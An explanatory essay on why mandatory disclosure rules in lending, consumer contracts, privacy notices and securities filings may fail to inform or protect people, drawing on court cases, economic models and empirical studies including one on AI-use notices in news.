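# Mandatory disclosure rules and why they may fail to inform or protect investors and the public

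## How a disclosure rule is supposed to work

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish information, or to report it to an authority, without any duty to change conduct. For example, a food company must print a biscuit's fat content on the packet, but the rule doesn't limit how much fat the biscuit can contain. Lawmakers hope that people will use the information, and that the company will behave better because people might use it. Governments require disclosure about loans, shares, medicines, drinking water and political donations, and recently about the development of advanced AI.

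Lending illustrates how mandatory disclosure differs from voluntary disclosure and substantive regulation. A bank that advertises its low interest rate to win customers makes a voluntary disclosure. A usury law is a substantive rule because it forbids lenders to charge more than a set rate. The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968, a mandatory disclosure law, requires lenders to state their rates and fees, including the annual percentage rate (APR), a uniform measure of what credit costs. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) describe the Act as a prototype of consumer protection. A lender that charges 40 percent and discloses that rate complies with the Act, but would violate a usury law that capped rates at 30 percent.

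Every disclosure rule has an intended reader, whom its drafters expect to use the information. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of Fung, Graham and Weil's (2007) book on transparency policy, lists US federal rules for the main types of reader. A 2003 rule required nutrition labels to list trans fats for consumers, and a 2001 rule required mutual funds to show investors their after-tax returns. Carmakers have had to collect complaints about possible defects and report them to regulators since 2002. Community water systems have had to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants since 1998. Households can seldom choose another water supplier, so they read that report mostly as citizens, who can complain or vote.

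Regulators usually use disclosed information to help them exercise other powers. Complaints about a car can lead officials to investigate it, whereas the trans-fat figure has to work without such action. *International Transparency*, another chapter of the same book, distinguishes policies that use information itself as the regulatory tool from reporting that helps officials write and enforce rules.

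The people who use disclosed information may not be the ones legislators had in mind. Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966 to open government files to any person who asked. Fifteen years later, Fung and colleagues report, 82 percent of requests came from businesses, 9 percent from the press and 1 percent from individuals or public interest groups. A disclosure rule may depend more on intermediaries, such as journalists, analysts and watchdog groups who read on behalf of others, than on the public it is written for.

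### From the rule to the firm's conduct

A disclosure rule reaches a firm's conduct only through a chain of steps:

1. The rule specifies what the firm must report.
2. The firm writes the report.
3. Someone checks it.
4. A reader finds the report and understands it.
5. The reader acts on it.
6. The firm changes what it does.

Calorie counts on menus show how a failure at any one step can defeat a disclosure rule, even when every other step works. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires the counts, and Weil, Graham and Fung write in *Targeting Transparency* that the purpose is to enlist both restaurants and patrons against obesity. The regulator might let a restaurant count one dessert as three portions, which would make the printed number accurate but useless. The restaurant might print accurate numbers in pale gray type, or understate them by a fifth because nobody tests the food. A diner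 who does not know how many calories an adult needs in a day cannot tell whether 900 is a lot, and one who does know may order the burger anyway. If few customers switch to something lighter, the restaurant has little reason to change its recipes.

If each of the six links held four times in five, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about a quarter of the time (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). This figure is only illustrative, but it helps explain why Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that mandatory disclosure mostly fails, say that success takes an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and readers.

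The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because the chain need not run through every reader. A few attentive customers may be enough to change a firm's behavior if the firm cannot tell them from the rest, and one newspaper story can substitute for thousands of people reading the report. A restaurant worried about the number on its menu may also change the recipe before the menu is printed. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, another chapter of the book by Fung and colleagues, calls this process an "action cycle", in which people must first perceive and understand the new information.

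The idea is usually traced to Louis Brandeis, the American lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, who wrote in *Other People's Money* (1913) that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants." He wanted bankers who sold shares and bonds to print their own commissions in every prospectus and advertisement. He did not want the law to fix bankers' profits or stop investors from making bad bargains. He expected investors to refuse overpriced issues and commissions to fall as a result. He insisted on large type, because a British law had failed partly by requiring disclosure to officials but not to investors. Two US statutes later applied disclosure to the financial system. The Securities Act of 1933 governs what a company must tell investors before it sells them shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers trading afterwards and created the market regulator, the Securities and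 Exchange Commission. Congress extended disclosure to consumer credit in 1968. Courts developed a duty on doctors to inform patients before treatment, a 1990 law required nutrition labels, and health providers came to owe patients a notice on the use of their medical data. Fung and colleagues searched the federal rulebook for 1996 to 2005 and counted 133 new disclosure rules, almost a quarter of them financial.

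### Why firms do not simply volunteer the facts

A skeptic might doubt that firms need to be compelled to disclose, since a company with a good product wants customers to know about it, and customers ought to wonder about a company that says nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom formalized this argument, known as unraveling, in separate 1981 papers.

In a simple model, the quality of firms in a market is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. It can stay silent but cannot lie. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would value each one at the average, 1/2, so every firm better than 1/2 would gain by publishing its quality. Once those firms have published, the silent ones average 1/4, so the firms above 1/4 publish too, and the average drops to 1/8. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing.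 Buyers can then infer its quality from its silence, so they would learn nothing more from a mandate.

All of this depends on readers who think the worst of silence. Suppose that a share *s* of readers are trusting and treat a silent firm as average, worth 1/2. The rest reason correctly: if the silent firms are those below some threshold *t*, their average quality is *t*/2. The market as a whole then values a silent firm at

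*s*/2 + (1 − *s*)*t*/2.

A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well by speaking or by keeping quiet, so *t* must equal that value. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

If no readers are trusting, the threshold is zero and every firm discloses. If half of readers are trusting, the worst third of firms stay silent. Their true average quality is 1/6, but the market values them at twice that, 1/3. Even if only one reader in ten is trusting, the worst eleventh of firms stay silent, and these are probably the firms a regulator most wants to expose.

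The other assumptions can also fail. If proof costs an amount *c*, a firm will publish only when its quality minus *c* exceeds what it would get by staying silent, and the bottom 2*c* of the market stays silent even if every reader is suspicious. At a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth stays silent. A firm also cannot disclose what it has never measured, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it lacks the information or is hiding it. A mandate can address this by requiring the firm to collect the facts. Fung and colleagues note that some of the information disclosed under US rules was new even to the company that gathered it.

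Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple laboratory game to test how suspicious people are when information is withheld. A sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver had to act on what the sender revealed or withheld. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld information in line with how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed too little suspicion of silence, at least until they had repeated feedback.

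That last qualification matters outside the laboratory because a professional trader learns every week what was withheld, while a family takes out a mortgage only a few times in a lifetime. The experiment is therefore better evidence for mandates in household markets than in markets full of professionals, though it was a game with simple rules and can only suggest how large the effect is in either. Drawing on such research, a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure advises policymakers to help customers understand what a seller's silence means.

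Makers of low-fat salad dressings were already printing their fat content before US law required it, according to work by the economist Alan Mathios that Ben-Shahar and Schneider summarize. The mandatory label revealed the differences among the fattier dressings, and sales of the fattiest declined. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that the label caused the whole decline, since tastes were already changing and manufacturers were heavily advertising low-fat food. Still, voluntary disclosure had stopped short of the fattier dressings, much as the model with trusting readers predicts.

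The case for a disclosure rule is strongest where readers miss the obvious inference that withheld information is probably unfavorable. This is awkward for defenders of mandates, because those same readers must then make sense of a page of figures.

### Which facts a company must count as important

No company can report everything it knows, so a disclosure rule must specify what to report. In US securities law the standard is materiality, and the U.S. Supreme Court set the test for it in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on its board. The two companies then sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending that TSC sell all its assets to National in exchange for National's securities. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts, including that National's president chaired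 TSC's board.

The appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court found this too loose and held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* give it weight when voting. The Court also described a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would probably have seen as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The statement had already disclosed the 34 percent stake and the five directors out of ten, so the justices would not declare the missing chairmanship material as a matter of law.

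The justices set a higher standard because they feared that managers facing heavy liability for leaving out minor facts may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The danger of too much disclosure has been part of the legal test since that 1976 decision.

Uncertain events are harder to judge, because a reasonable investor may care a great deal about one that probably won't happen. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. During that period its representatives were meeting with Combustion Engineering's, and Combustion bought the company at $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, which forbids false statements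 of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Basic's proposed rule that merger talks become material only once the parties have agreed on price and structure. The Court extended the *TSC* test to Rule 10b-5. For events that may or may not happen, it adopted a lower court's test from the 1960s, which weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. Being bought out is the most important thing that can happen to a small firm, so even early and doubtful talks may be material. For example, a hypothetical 5 percent chance of an event that would halve a company's value is an expected loss of 2.5 percent, which is larger than a sure loss of 1 percent. The Court did not require this calculation, however, and endorsed an advisory committee's warning against reducing materiality to a formula.

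The materiality test has two limits. Materiality does not by itself create a duty to disclose; the Court treated the question of when a company must disclose as a separate one. Materiality also depends on what matters to an investor's decision, so a hazard that could injure bystanders without much reducing the company's value can be immaterial.

### Why legislators like disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider explain the popularity of mandates by the pressure on legislators after a scandal, when a family has lost its house or a patient has died and voters want something done. A disclosure bill costs the government almost nothing, since the expense falls on the firms being blamed. It leaves prices and products alone, which suits believers in free markets, and it respects the individual's right to choose. The Truth in Lending Act passed the Senate by 92 votes to 0, and the Patient Self-Determination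 Act, which makes hospitals tell patients about their right to refuse treatment, met no opposition in the Senate. Companies also resist less than one might expect. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that corporations would rather disclose than face other forms of regulation.

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Graham and Weil describe a more contentious process, in which disclosure laws had to overcome interests that favored secrecy and often passed as last-ditch compromises or late additions to larger bills. They also write that policymakers had seen the shortcomings of conventional regulation and wanted ways to handle problems that do not fit standardized rules. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company will resist a reporting duty when the alternative is no law at all but readily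 accept it when the alternative is a cap or a ban.

Disclosure mandates tend to grow once they are in place. If the problem returns, lawmakers can conclude that the disclosure needs improving, and the change is easy to pass because it, too, costs little and faces little opposition. American mortgage lenders already had to make many disclosures before the subprime crisis. In 2008 Congress added another, a more inclusive version of the APR, which borrowers must receive three days before the deal.

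## Whether people read and understand what is disclosed

In 2008, Congress added the revised APR to the many disclosures that borrowers already received. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) reports that an American borrower receives at least 50 forms at a mortgage closing, easily more than a hundred pages. The piece summarizes the book of the same name, in which he and Schneider expanded their earlier article. They conclude that lawmakers should abandon mandatory disclosure because it has failed in many fields and redesigning it will not fix it.

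In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard notice, whose contents a lawmaker picks in advance for an inexperienced person facing a complex choice. They do not claim that information never helps anyone. Such notices are based on the assumption that people want to make the choice and will put effort into it. *TMI?*, a review of the book (Bubb 2015), cites some of the evidence against this. Half the patients in one study wanted their doctor to choose the treatment, and employees typically spend less than an hour deciding how to invest their retirement savings. Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, said of his own home-loan papers, "I didn't read, I just signed."

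Many borrowers could not have understood the papers, though Posner presumably could. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a medical association's count of well over 40 million American adults who are functionally illiterate and another 50 million who read only marginally well. Yet banks' privacy notices require the reading skills of a third- or fourth-year college student. People have even more trouble with numbers. In one standard test, they estimate how often a coin will land heads in 1,000 tosses, calculate 1 percent of 1,000, and write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. Among women of above-average literacy, 30 percent got every question wrong and 16 percent got all three right.

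Even a good reader may lack the background to interpret a plain fact. In one study, people choosing a health plan took high hospitalization rates for pneumonia as a sign that the plan was generous about hospital care, when the rates actually pointed to a failure to vaccinate. Patients also forget much of what they are told in consent discussions. They can recall about a third of the basic facts when asked open-ended questions and about half when asked multiple-choice ones.

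Reformers usually propose simpler forms, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that technical words stand for complicated ideas, and explaining those ideas without them takes so many more sentences that the form becomes too long again. A carefully written plain-language guide for prostate-cancer patients still required a seventh-grade reading level, which would exclude roughly half the population. Reducing everything to one number leaves out too much. A borrower can use the APR to compare two thirty-year fixed-rate loans, but not to decide whether a lower rate is worth a penalty for paying the loan off early.

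The argument that disclosure fails combines several claims that need separate evidence. People may never open a disclosure, they may misunderstand it, or they may understand it and act as they did before. A shorter text might reduce misunderstanding but can do little for people who never open it.

### Opening the document

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether people read fine print, because people don't like to admit that they sign without reading. Even so, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a survey of 144 computer security professionals in Britain, the United States and the European Union in which fewer than 11 percent in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited.

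Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, used browsing records to measure how often shoppers open software license agreements, the contracts that govern use of the software. In the published version, they tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, recording which pages each visitor opened, in what order, and for how long. They separated shoppers from people who had come for a manual or an entertaining advertisement, and counted visits to the license agreement that lasted at least one second. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

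These shoppers could reach a license with a click and compare it with a rival's in minutes, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms. Few shoppers opened a license, but in an earlier version of the study, with 66 companies, they were more likely to do so for small firms and for somewhat suspicious products such as freeware. Shoppers who ignore a well-known company's license may be sensibly relying on its reputation.

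Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people read online policies before agreeing to them. They had 543 undergraduates sign up for an invented social network called NameDrop. A "quick join" option let participants accept the privacy policy without seeing it, and 74 percent chose it. The policy would take about half an hour to read at normal speed, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, with a median of 14 seconds. All participants then had to go through the terms of service, where the researchers had planted clauses saying that NameDrop would share users' data with the National Security Agency and employers and take their first-born child as payment. Some 98 percent missed the clauses, and 93 percent agreed to the terms.

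Students might be unusually careless, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that 77.6 percent skipped the privacy policy and 83.4 percent accepted terms requiring them to hand over a kidney or other "redundant organ". Yet in a separate survey the researchers cite, 65 percent of people over 50 said they read such policies.

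The NameDrop participants were probably somewhat more careless than people usually are, because they were evaluating a website for a study and had little reason to worry about what they signed. Yet the software shoppers, who were about to spend their own money, opened even fewer documents. Placement seems to explain part of the gap, since NameDrop put the choice to read right beside the choice to join. In another experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, people who had a 451-word policy directly in front of them looked at it for close to a minute, about half the time needed to read it. That is a far larger share than 14 seconds on a document of several thousand words.

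People also skip privacy policies because they want to get to the site itself. Obar (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, quotes a student who called it a hassle to deal with "boring pages about privacy and security" when the site offered something more interesting. Even a shorter policy would delay people who join a social network to see their friends.

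### Understanding the text

Mortgage borrowers have more reason to pay attention. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested 819 recent borrowers for the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. Half used the forms then in use, and half used a new three-page form that the economists had designed. The new form put all the key costs on the first page and left out less important or confusing items. Each person received the forms for two hypothetical loans and answered questions such as which loan was cheaper and how much cash was due at closing.

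Borrowers who used the existing forms answered 61 percent of the questions correctly on average. Half could not identify the loan amount, a third could not tell which loan cost less, and three-quarters did not notice substantial charges for optional credit insurance. With the new form, the average score rose to 80 percent, and the share who could identify the total up-front charges rose by 66 percentage points.

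These results count against the claim that complex matters cannot be made simple. The new form raised the average score by 22 points for the more complicated loans and 16 points for the simple ones. The old forms confused borrowers with good credit as well as those with poor credit. Customers of mainstream lenders scored 62.0 percent on them, and customers of subprime lenders scored 59.6 percent. But with the new form, as with the old, 30 percent of borrowers did not notice that the loan ended in a large balloon payment, a lump sum that could cause an unprepared family to lose its house.

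The test also left out most of what makes a real closing difficult, such as having to find the form among 50 others or listen to a broker while reading it. Lacko and Pappalardo interviewed 36 other recent borrowers, who brought their own loan papers. Many had loans that cost considerably more than they believed or contained penalties they did not know about, and some seemed to discover this during the interview. Several of the confused borrowers had spent a lot of time comparing offers.

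Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested a similar idea and got a very different result. They had a market research firm run an online survey about risky sexual behavior and randomly varied its privacy notice. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes six versions of one policy, ranging from a notice that followed every recommended practice, such as clear titles and concrete examples, to one that followed none. A control group saw a blank screen. The better formats had little or no effect on whether respondents understood the notice, what rights they expected, or how much they were willing to reveal.

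Ben-Shahar had already published the opinion that such notices are useless, and he and Chilton knew that readers might distrust a result that agreed with him. So they circulated a draft of the paper to colleagues before collecting the data, which makes it harder to suspect them of designing the study to get the result he expected.

Simplification probably helps people who are already looking for something and does little for everyone else, which would explain why the two experiments had different results. The mortgage borrowers had to answer questions with the form in front of them, so a good layout helped them find the figures. The survey respondents had no question in mind and could skip the notice. Simpler forms should therefore help a borrower comparing two offers, but simpler privacy notices will probably do little, because few people consult them for any purpose.

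Even careful reading does not guarantee that people understand a disclosure. The law school also describes an experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, in which 1,441 American users of social media and email read excerpts about Facebook's facial recognition or Google's scanning of email. Some excerpts were vague and others explicit. The participants showed signs of having read carefully, but the wording made no measurable difference to their views. With either wording, many thought the practices were highly intrusive and believed they had agreed to them.

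### Acting on the information

Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents revealed as much about their sex lives after a clear warning as after a muddled one. However, people who have started a survey on that subject may already have decided to answer it, leaving little room for the notice to affect them. In *The Failure of Transparency*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Ben-Shahar (2017) argued much more broadly that the APR had failed to improve borrowing decisions and that credit-card notices designed with the help of behavioral scientists had "almost microscopic" effects. An essay in The Regulatory Review offers some support, reporting that ratings of dialysis centers posted by Medicare, the US health program for older people, did not affect the centers' patient numbers.

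A recent experiment on AI in journalism found that a notice can change what people do, though perhaps not in the way its supporters would like. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people around a research campus to read short news articles that a language model had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. In two later sessions, half saw a one-line notice about the use of AI, and the other half saw a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, mentioned a human editor's review and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers could spend a token to see an article's source, and at the end of each session they decided whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet.

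| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust scores fell clearly only for lifestyle articles with the detailed notice. But 22 of the 34 people in the final analysis said they preferred the detailed version. Six other participants were left out of the analysis because they had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session, even though the researchers had told them to read it.

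The sample is too small to settle much. The overall fall in subscriptions under the detailed notice narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant for articles that AI had largely written. The session without a notice always came first, so boredom may explain some of the later reluctance to subscribe. If the pattern holds, publishers who can choose the length of the notice have good reason to keep it to one line, because readers ask for a full account but are less likely to subscribe to an outlet that provides one.

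### How notices crowd one another out

Each of these experiments tested a single notice. Ben-Shahar distinguishes overload, which is too much information in one document, from accumulation, which is too many documents. After the financial crisis, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a new mortgage form that did well in its tests, but borrowers still received it as one of at least 50 forms. Other laws required the rest, and no single agency had the authority to reduce the total number. He compares public attention to an overgrazed common pasture, because each lawmaker adds a disclosure without considering how much attention it takes from the others.

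In his testimony to Congress, he quoted a decade-old estimate that reading every privacy notice a typical person receives in a year would take 76 full-time days and cost the economy $781 billion. At eight hours a day, 76 days is 608 hours, enough to read about three policies of NameDrop's length every day of the year. Shared among 200 million people, $781 billion comes to about $6.40 for each of those hours, close to the federal minimum wage of the time, so either the estimate put a very low value on people's time or the 76 days came from the upper end of a range. Almost no one could do even a third of that reading.

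Suppose that reading all of her privacy notices would take someone 608 hours a year, and she spends an hour a week on them. She can read about 8.6 percent. If new laws add a tenth to the total reading time, her share drops to 7.8 percent, and the chance that she reads any given older notice falls by about one-eleventh. An agency that tests only its own form will not detect this drop.

The calculation assumes that she picks notices at random. In practice, people can skip the toaster's warning label and save their effort for the mortgage form, so the label takes very little attention away from the form. Accumulated notices therefore do the most damage when the important one arrives with trivial ones and looks like them, as at a mortgage closing. Students in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's study who felt more overloaded with information also read less of the terms of service.

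### Whether a few careful readers are enough

Defenders of free contracting have long held that most customers don't need to read anything. The law professor Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that an informed minority can protect the rest, as long as sellers cannot tell the two groups apart.

The argument depends on how many readers there are. Suppose that a seller earns a margin *m* on each copy of a program, that a share *q* of buyers read the contract, and that a fairer term would cost the seller *c* per copy. With the fair term it earns *m* − *c* per potential buyer. Without the term it loses all the readers and earns (1 − *q*)*m*. The fair term pays only if

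*c* < *qm*.

If a seller makes $30 on each copy and a third of buyers read, the proportion in one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, the seller will spend up to $10 a copy to keep those readers. If only two buyers in a thousand read, it will spend up to 6 cents a copy.

Bakos and colleagues made a comparable estimate for software, using the cost of providing maintenance and support. They found that a seller would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer that one term, and that this would probably remain true with ten or even a hundred times as many readers. The informed-minority argument is therefore a poor defense of unread software licenses. In a separate study of 647 licenses, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all were tougher on buyers than the legal default, but not all were as harsh as the law allows. Concern for reputation may be restraining some sellers.

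The reply is more plausible where the disclosure is a price. An early study of the Truth in Lending Act, which Bakos and colleagues cite, found that the share of families who could accurately estimate the interest rate on their loans rose from about 14 percent to 21 percent after the Act. That gain is modest, and borrowers who know the rate on their loan don't necessarily shop for a better one. Still, 21 percent is a hundred times the share of shoppers who opened a software license. The mortgage-form tests also support the reply, since a better form would make it easier for borrowers to join the informed minority. That minority may be larger still in share markets, where professionals read company filings for a living.

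### Whether the critics have chosen the right target

Another contributor to The Regulatory Review accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of passing over successes and of mixing disclosures required by law with terms that companies write for themselves. Their book pictures the enormous scroll of terms for Apple's iTunes, much of which private lawyers wrote to protect the company and no government required. The second criticism also applies to some of the best-known evidence. Software licenses and NameDrop's terms of service are contracts that firms draft for their own benefit, so the fact that people ignore them is only indirect evidence about mandatory disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission tested forms that the law did require, and its results were the most encouraging of the group. However, the essay's own list of successes is uneven, because it includes Energy Star, a label for efficient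 appliances that manufacturers adopt voluntarily.

A different objection, from the essay that reported the dialysis ratings, is that a disclosure rule can work even if consumers ignore it. Death rates fell at the badly rated centers even though patients had not gone elsewhere. Experiments on reading cannot refute this, because they do not test whether firms change their conduct out of embarrassment or because the rule made them measure something for the first time.

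Bubb accepts the case against disclosures that try to equip people for careful deliberation. He thinks it doesn't apply to disclosures meant to shift a quick, intuitive judgment, although he criticizes that approach on other grounds. He would replace the book's presumption against disclosure with tests of which disclosures work. Lacko and Pappalardo's results support him because they show how much two versions of the same disclosure can differ. The results for the AI notices also support him, though more awkwardly, because the version readers preferred was also the one that put them off subscribing.

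The law professor Lauren Willis, in The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease*, agrees that disclosure usually fails but blames the lack of other regulation. A firm that makes thousands of sales can put far more work into drafting pages of complicated terms than a customer who buys once can put into studying them. She discusses the "yo-yo" car sale, in which a dealer hands over the keys before a lender has approved the financing, and later pushes the buyer into a more expensive loan. By then the buyer has given up her old car and stopped looking for credit. Willis argues that the law should ban this sale, however well the dealer explains it.

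She also thinks people want disclosures they do not read, because they assume that terms a company is willing to reveal cannot be very bad. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents fit this description fairly well. Those who saw the fullest version of the notice were told that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies, yet they were pleased with the policy, as was the group that saw a blank screen. The email users' belief that they had consented to "creepy" scanning, whatever the wording, also supports her view.

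Unread terms can also harm consumers later. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, ran four studies of contracts that a seller had obtained by deception. Clauses that consumers had not read when they signed still had a significant and detrimental psychological effect on them once they discovered the deception. This is a problem for Ben-Shahar's suggestion that little is lost by abandoning disclosure. If a company can still hold customers to terms they never read, requiring fewer notices will leave them just as exposed. Willis would change the law so that people could not sign away important rights in this way. Ben-Shahar and Schneider agree with her on that point, writing near the end of their book that disclosure alone "should not have legal consequences."

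## Whether company filings protect investors

Few shareholders read annual reports, but company filings can still help those who don't. Everyone who buys a share at a given moment pays about the same price. If professional investors read the filings and trade on what they learn, the price moves to reflect that information, and people who have read nothing can buy at that price.

### How a filing can help people who never open it

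Suppose that a company's shares trade at $50. A note in its annual report, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 10-K, shows that it owes its pensioners $8 a share more than investors had assumed. An analyst at an investment fund finds the note, and the fund sells its shares. It may also sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The fund has reason to keep selling until the price falls to about $42. A nurse who buys shares for her retirement the following week pays about $42, even though she has never heard of the pension debt.

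The law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman (1984), in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, explained how a minority of professional traders can set the price for everyone. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Basic v. Levinson*, in which the company Basic had denied that it was in merger talks. The Court let judges presume that shareholders who sold had relied on the market price, so the shareholders did not have to show that they had read Basic's denials.

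The nurse is protected only as a buyer. People who already owned the shares lost $8 when the price fell on the news. Even a share bought at a fair price can fall the next day.

The filing must also contain the fact, and the fact must be true. Someone with money has to find it, understand it and be free to trade on it. Short selling matters here because a pessimist who owns no shares has no other direct way to push the price down. Finally, the research has to pay for itself. If reading and analyzing a filing costs *c*, and a fund can trade *n* shares before the price adjusts, the work is worthwhile only when the price is wrong by more than

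*c*/*n*.

If research costs $20,000 and the fund can trade 100,000 shares, it will correct any pricing error larger than 20 cents a share. In a small company where it can trade only 5,000 shares, errors of up to $4 a share can persist. If a clear, standardized filing cuts the research cost to $2,000, that limit drops to 40 cents. This calculation leaves out the risk that the fund finds nothing, but it suggests that a filing should matter most for companies that few professionals follow.

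Sanford Grossman, who helped develop the unraveling argument, and Joseph Stiglitz extended the point about costs in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected all information, nobody would profit from research, so nobody would do it, and prices would stop reflecting that information. Some mispricing therefore has to remain for investors to profit from reading filings.

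### Whether a market needs the mandate

Opponents of mandatory disclosure argue that companies seeking investors' money will volunteer any information worth more to investors than it costs to provide, because investors will otherwise pay less for the shares. The economist George Stigler doubted in the 1960s that the SEC had improved on voluntary disclosure, and the accounting scholar George Benston pointed out that most companies on the New York Stock Exchange had published their sales figures before the law required it. Mandates also cost money, and companies can avoid them by staying private, which leaves ordinary investors with fewer companies to invest in.

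In *Empowering Investors*, Roberta Romano (1998) proposed to settle whether required filings protect investors by letting each company choose the SEC, a state or a foreign country as its securities regulator. If the SEC's rules are worth their cost, investors should pay more for shares covered by them, and companies would choose the SEC.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel (1984), in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*, argued that without a mandate, each company will disclose less than investors as a group would want, because some of the benefits go to people other than its own shareholders. An airline that reports falling bookings also tells investors something about every other airline, and may help its competitors, but it bears the whole cost of the report. A common format adds to the benefit of a mandate because figures are more useful when investors can compare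 them. Easterbrook and Fischel's defense of mandates was qualified. They rejected the popular argument that mandates shield naive investors, because they thought the market price already protects them, and they thought the evidence too weak to show that the benefits of the US system exceeded its costs.

John Coffee (1984) made a more confident case in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System*. He argued that research on shares is a public good, because an analyst who trades on a discovery reveals it through the price, so the market produces too little research. The research that does take place is often wasteful, since ten funds may each pay to estimate a figure that the company already has and could publish once. Coffee also doubted that managers would always want what shareholders want. For example, managers who plan to buy the company themselves can benefit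 from withholding good news to keep the price low.

### Tests of the securities laws

Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared large new share issues from 1923–1928 with issues from 1949–1955, after the SEC began reviewing prospectuses. He followed each issue for five years and measured its price against the market. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth relative to the market in the first year. By the fifth year, the 1920s issues had fallen to about 58 percent of their starting value relative to the market, and the later ones to about 70 percent. The difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler concluded that registration with the SEC had done little for buyers.

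Irwin Friend and Edward Herman (1964) replied in *The S.E.C. Through a Glass Darkly* that Stigler had made errors in his data and had played down a difference that favored the later period. They also disputed his explanation of why the performance of new issues varied much less after the law than before it. Stigler suggested that the SEC had kept out unusually good ventures along with unusually bad ones, whereas Friend and Herman thought that better-informed buyers were making fewer large mistakes. Comparing averages from the two periods can't show which explanation is right, because the economy, the exchanges and the kinds of company selling shares had all changed.

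In *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information and the Performance of New Issues* (1989), Carol Simon compared new issues on the New York Stock Exchange with those on smaller exchanges. She found that the Act made little difference to average returns on New York Stock Exchange issues, but that buyers of shares in untested companies on the smaller exchanges stopped overpaying after it passed. Returns also varied less in both groups. These results are roughly what one would expect if disclosure matters most where few others are researching the companies.

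In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market*, Benston (1973) studied the effects of the 1934 Act, which governs reporting by companies whose shares already trade. He compared companies that had published their sales before the Act with companies that the Act forced to publish them, and found no measurable effect on the second group's share prices. But the comparison could not detect a benefit that reached both groups, such as greater confidence that the published figures were honest.

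A later change in the law, in 1964, allowed a better test. Until then, the periodic reporting rules covered companies listed on exchanges but not those whose shares traded over the counter, through networks of dealers. Congress extended the rules to the larger over-the-counter companies. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the affected companies with listed companies of similar size and valuation that had already been reporting. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, the most affected companies' shares returned 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than expected from the comparison. These shares gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

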